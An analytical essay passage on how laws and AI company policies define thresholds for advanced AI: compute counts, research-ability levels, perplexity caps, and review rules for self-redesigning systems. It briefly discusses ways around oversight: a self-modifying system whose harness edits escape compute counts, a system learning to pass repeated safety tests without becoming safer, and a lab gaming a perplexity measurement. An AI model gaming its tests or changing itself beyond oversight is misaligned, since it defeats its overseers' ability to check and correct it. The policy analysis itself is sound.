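Brockman's "AGI era" remark in September 2026 came just over four months after the April revision. By then, declaring AGI could not reduce OpenAI's payments to Microsoft or take away Microsoft's license, so the remark can't have been an attempt to do either.

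Before April, a verified declaration of AGI would have saved OpenAI billions of dollars, so the contract gave it a reason to claim AGI early. That doesn't fit well with the idea that OpenAI was waiting until it could use the word safely. There is no public sign that it ever asked for a verdict. It may have doubted that it would win, or decided that a fight with a major shareholder would hurt it more than the payments did. The clause also didn't keep Altman from saying "we built AGI" on a podcast, though a casual remark is much less risky than a formal declaration.

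Other explanations have nothing to do with Microsoft. GPT-6 Astra was much stronger than anything OpenAI had released before April, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. We can't tell from the timing alone which of these mattered most.

The timing affects how much weight the claim deserves. In March, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel, and Microsoft would have had reason to contest it because billions of dollars were at stake. In September, Brockman could leave the question to users, and Microsoft had no payments to lose if users said yes.

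## Legal and company thresholds for advanced AI

Microsoft and OpenAI could replace AGI with a date because they were mainly settling who paid whom and for how long. Lawmakers can't do that, because a safety rule has to apply to some AI models and not to others. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both avoid the term "AGI" and start from the amount of computing used to train a model. AI companies have written their own capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger action under a policy. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested using a measure of how well a model predicts text.

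### Counting operations

The AI Act has special duties for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever the best models improve and would be hard to apply without a number, so the Act presumes that a general-purpose model meets it if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on, for example, its benchmark results or number of users.

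SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a report on each new model above that level and tell California about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The framework must explain the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, which the law lets the company set itself.

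Developers can estimate training compute before they start. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × words or word fragments in the training data

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. An inspector can check this figure against the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second will do about 10²⁵ in 30 days. Few other facts about a model are so easy to verify, but the inspector needs access to the company's records, which companies usually keep secret from competitors.

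Training compute is only loosely connected to what a model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that laws on frontier AI mostly assume that bigger training runs produce more advanced abilities, just as companies were turning to methods that let a model reason for longer when someone uses it. That extra reasoning doesn't count toward training compute, and neither does a better harness, such as the tax software that would have corrected most of Gemini's arithmetic.

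Better training methods cause a similar problem. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, roughly the estimate Cunningham and colleagues used. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ in about two years, so a rule fixed at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. If AI doubled the pace of that research, the same drop would take about one year.

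This has already started to happen. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The figure includes training after the first stage, as backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

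McCandlish argued that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left that summer's break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'. backslashN saw a wider problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less computing than people assumed, someone might be able to train a dangerous one on an unmonitored cluster.

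A low threshold makes sense if crossing it only requires a company to run tests. Suppose testing a model costs $1 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. Testing is then worth the money for any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. The same threshold would be much harder to defend if crossing it meant a ban.

### When a changed model counts as new

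The AI Act puts its duties on a model's "provider", which has to be a person or an organization. A company that changes someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission expected few modifications to be that large at first.

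A company that downloads a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations becomes a provider if it retrains the model with more than 10²⁵ operations. If the model retrains itself every night with 5 × 10²² operations, each night uses less than 0.2% of the operations in the original training. The company would reach the limit after 200 nights if regulators added the nights together, but would never reach it if they treated each night as a separate modification.

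Comparing each change with the latest version instead of the original would be even more permissive. A model's total training compute could grow by 30% ten times, almost fourteenfold overall (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8), without any single step exceeding a third. The sensible reading is to add up all the changes since the last assessed version. SB 53 avoids part of this problem because its threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the original training plus any later training or other material modifications by the developer.

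The rule matters less when the original developer runs the loop. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Yampolskiy asks what "self" means once a system has replaced most of its code. Under the guidelines, it is still the same model, and the same company is still responsible for it, until someone starts a new large training run. The company's duties therefore stay in force, but earlier test results may no longer be accurate after the model changes.

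The rule also misses improvements made without training, and adding up the computing can't fix that. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by editing only its harness, which would add nothing to a count of training operations.

### Thresholds for AI research ability

Capability thresholds are meant to measure the danger more directly. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The companies revise these policies often, so the table gives the date of each version.

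| Policy | Lower level | Higher level | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", roughly two years of average progress in one | tighter security at each level, and from the lower level a written case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
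| OpenAI, April 2025 | as useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | strong security at the lower level; at the higher one, a halt to development until adequate safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" after use of the model | can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at similar cost | tighter security at each level, and a safety review that can cover large internal deployments |

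These thresholds are much closer to what people worry about than an operation count is. They also don't require deciding whether a model is generally intelligent.

These thresholds are hard to measure, though. Many employees do things that nobody has written a test for, so Anthropic used tests of software and research tasks as an early warning. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them, and Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey instead. None of the 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their opinion is relevant evidence, but they worked for the company that would have had to act if they had said it could.

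The thresholds based on speed have a different weakness. They detect an acceleration only after it has happened. If "several months" in OpenAI's policy means three, a system working at five times the 2024 pace will produce 15 months' worth of progress before it meets that condition. OpenAI's other condition, a superhuman research agent, is supposed to give earlier warning, but it has no numerical threshold.

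### What happened to earlier versions

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of what a model at its lower level could do. The next version, in February 2025, replaced this with progress "substantially accelerating". Readers could check the first wording against a measurement, but under the second they could agree on the measurement and still disagree about whether a model had reached the level.

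OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, defined its highest level of autonomy partly as doing AI research without human help. Its example was finding and confirming a way to halve the computing needed for training. One such discovery would fall well short of the 2025 standard, which requires either superhuman research ability or a fivefold speedup lasting months. OpenAI said it revised the framework in 2025 to focus on severe harms that are plausible and measurable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had also quietly stopped requiring safety tests of models given further training. This omission is serious for systems that retrain themselves.

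On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard required for its next safety level to exclude some attacks by insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under the narrowed standard. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, complained that lowering a requirement at the last minute to meet it defeats the purpose of having one. The old standard may have been unrealistic because insider attacks are very hard to stop, but Anthropic had more than a year to find that out.

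A larger change came in February 2026, the same month Opus 4.6 saturated most of the research tests. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors continued. The company also argued that testing methods were too immature to show clearly whether a model near a threshold had crossed it. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could rise gradually and never trigger an alarm.

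Kaplan's argument is a good reason to want rules that bind every company, which Anthropic has since asked for, but a weaker reason for a company to make its own threshold vaguer. A company could keep a clear threshold, so that everyone would at least know when a model crossed it, and say openly that it will not stop unilaterally when that happens.

The revisions have continued, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. If crossing a threshold puts a company at a disadvantage, the company has a reason to prefer that its models cross it later. Fletcher and Khan (2026) made this point about the Microsoft agreement in *Pathways to AGI*, where they suggested that its threshold might reward delay, ambiguity and "definitional drift". The timing of these changes is consistent with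 that explanation, but also with the innocent one that people notice a badly written rule only when they have to use it.

The best protection against shifting definitions is a public record of the original ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and date of each safety goal that the company has completed or changed. One goal was to build an automated system that found at least as many ways around Anthropic's safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty program. Anthropic judged that it had met that goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, and removed it from the active list. Outsiders can still compare the result with what the company promised in February.

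### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's proposal uses a quantity that researchers already track. A language model's first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict the next fragment of a text. Its *perplexity* measures how uncertain it is on text it hasn't seen. Suppose a model gives the correct next fragment a probability of 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.5. Its average log-perplexity is

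(−ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 − ln 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.92

and its perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5. On average, it is as uncertain as someone choosing between two and a half equally likely options. Lower is better.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026) that laboratories should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. He thinks most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of text. He published OpenAI's figures, some of which appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column assumes natural logarithms.

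| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the proposal's two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a laboratory must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they didn't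 propose a number, an inspector or a penalty.

The measure saturates more slowly than a benchmark. It also responds to better training methods as well as to more computing, so it would have reflected the efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. A system that redesigned its own pretraining would get a lower perplexity whether or not anyone understood the new method.

Perplexity is a strange way to compare AI with people, however. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people are worse at predicting the next token than even small language models. By that standard AI passed human level years ago, but perplexity can't show how AI compares with people at anything else. Nor can anyone tell in advance from perplexity which abilities will appear at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk,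 observed that nobody had predicted this, in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Perplexity is also hard to compare between laboratories, because the score depends on the text and on how the model divides it into fragments. If a model's total log-loss on a passage is 90, the average per fragment is 0.90 with 100 fragments but 0.82 with 110. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Laboratories could fix this by averaging over characters and using the same text, but they would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

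### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own curve and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he argued that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, especially that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, rewards a model for doing tasks well. It teaches skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code, but doesn't affect the pretrained model's perplexity. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although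 GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap for models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models of this kind with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at their frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the frontier gains 10 points a year, a perfectly enforced cap would slow it to about 5. Ivanov doubts that the result applies neatly to the leading private models, especially once a cap leaves only other kinds of improvement available. Laboratories would then put more money and people into those, so the slowdown could be smaller.

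A cap could therefore make matters worse. According to Lorica's summary, Kaplan worries that laboratories would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the delay to find better training methods. They might then advance in a single jump when the limit loosened. A laboratory could also technically comply by training a model to be bad at predicting the particular text used for the measurement.

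These objections count against using perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki had proposed using it with other measurements. A cap can be imperfect and still slow progress considerably, for example by half. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around. It is probably most useful for alerting outsiders when a laboratory's pretraining has suddenly improved.

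### Comparing the triggers

The table also includes a limit on the speed of progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

| Trigger | Clarity | Link to the harm | Resistance to gaming | Validity after self-redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | high | weak | hard to fake, easy to avoid through efficiency | poor: misses code edits and cheap retraining |
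| AI research ability | low | strong | weak if the company writes and runs the test | good, but only for the version tested |
| Perplexity | high within one laboratory, low between them | moderate | weak without shared secret text | mixed: registers better pretraining, misses the rest |
| Speed of progress | depends on the measure of progress | strong for runaway improvement | moderate | good, but late |

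The clear triggers have the weakest links to harm, probably because people can count operations without deciding what matters about a model. Judging a model's research ability, like judging whether it is AGI, requires choosing tasks, comparisons and a pass mark. A rule could use the operation count to select models for inspection, then use the inspection results to determine what the developer has to do. The European and Californian laws already work roughly this way, though California leaves more of the second step to the company.

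A developer below the 10²⁵ compute threshold should also have to report if its AI makes large changes to its own code or training without human approval. This condition would be less precise than the compute threshold, but a company could check it from the system's change log.

### Who may move the line, and how often to look

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, as long as the European Parliament and the member states' governments don't object. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Companies can revise their own policies quickly.

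Companies that can revise their thresholds quickly can keep up with improving models, but they can also lower a standard the week before a launch. One compromise would be to let a company tighten a threshold immediately but require it to allow three months, say, for outside comment before loosening one. Fixing a bad rule would take a little longer, but a company that wanted to weaken a rule to release a particular model would usually have to delay the release.

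Scheduled reviews rely on little happening between them. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons slightly more than triple in six months. If self-redesign cut the doubling time to one month, they would grow 64-fold. The August risk report lists among its limitations the chance that relevant capabilities will change suddenly.

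More frequent testing helps but has drawbacks. If a daily test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will produce three or four a year, and people may start to ignore them. Making the test harder to trigger would reduce false alarms but also delay a real one. A system given similar tests every day may also learn to pass them without becoming safer, as happens with reused benchmarks.

People outside the company also need to be able to see what it is developing. The riskiest period for self-redesign may come before a model is on sale, when the developer is using it for research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last is well ahead of the best model it has released. Rules that apply only at launch would not cover any of the three. Anthropic has begun to work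 with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they monitor how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how computing power is used. These evaluators could notice a change between scheduled tests, though they currently have access at the company's invitation.

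A third option is to require testing when a system changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. A system could propose a new version of itself at any time, but the old version would stay in use until the new one had passed fresh tests that the system could neither see nor alter. Small edits could go through a quick check, with a full assessment once they added up to a set amount. If a full assessment took two days, a system that could rewrite itself every night would have to wait, so the rule would also limit how fast it could change. Developers would dislike the delay, and an ambitious one might be tempted to classify every edit as small. But the test results would at least describe the version people were using.
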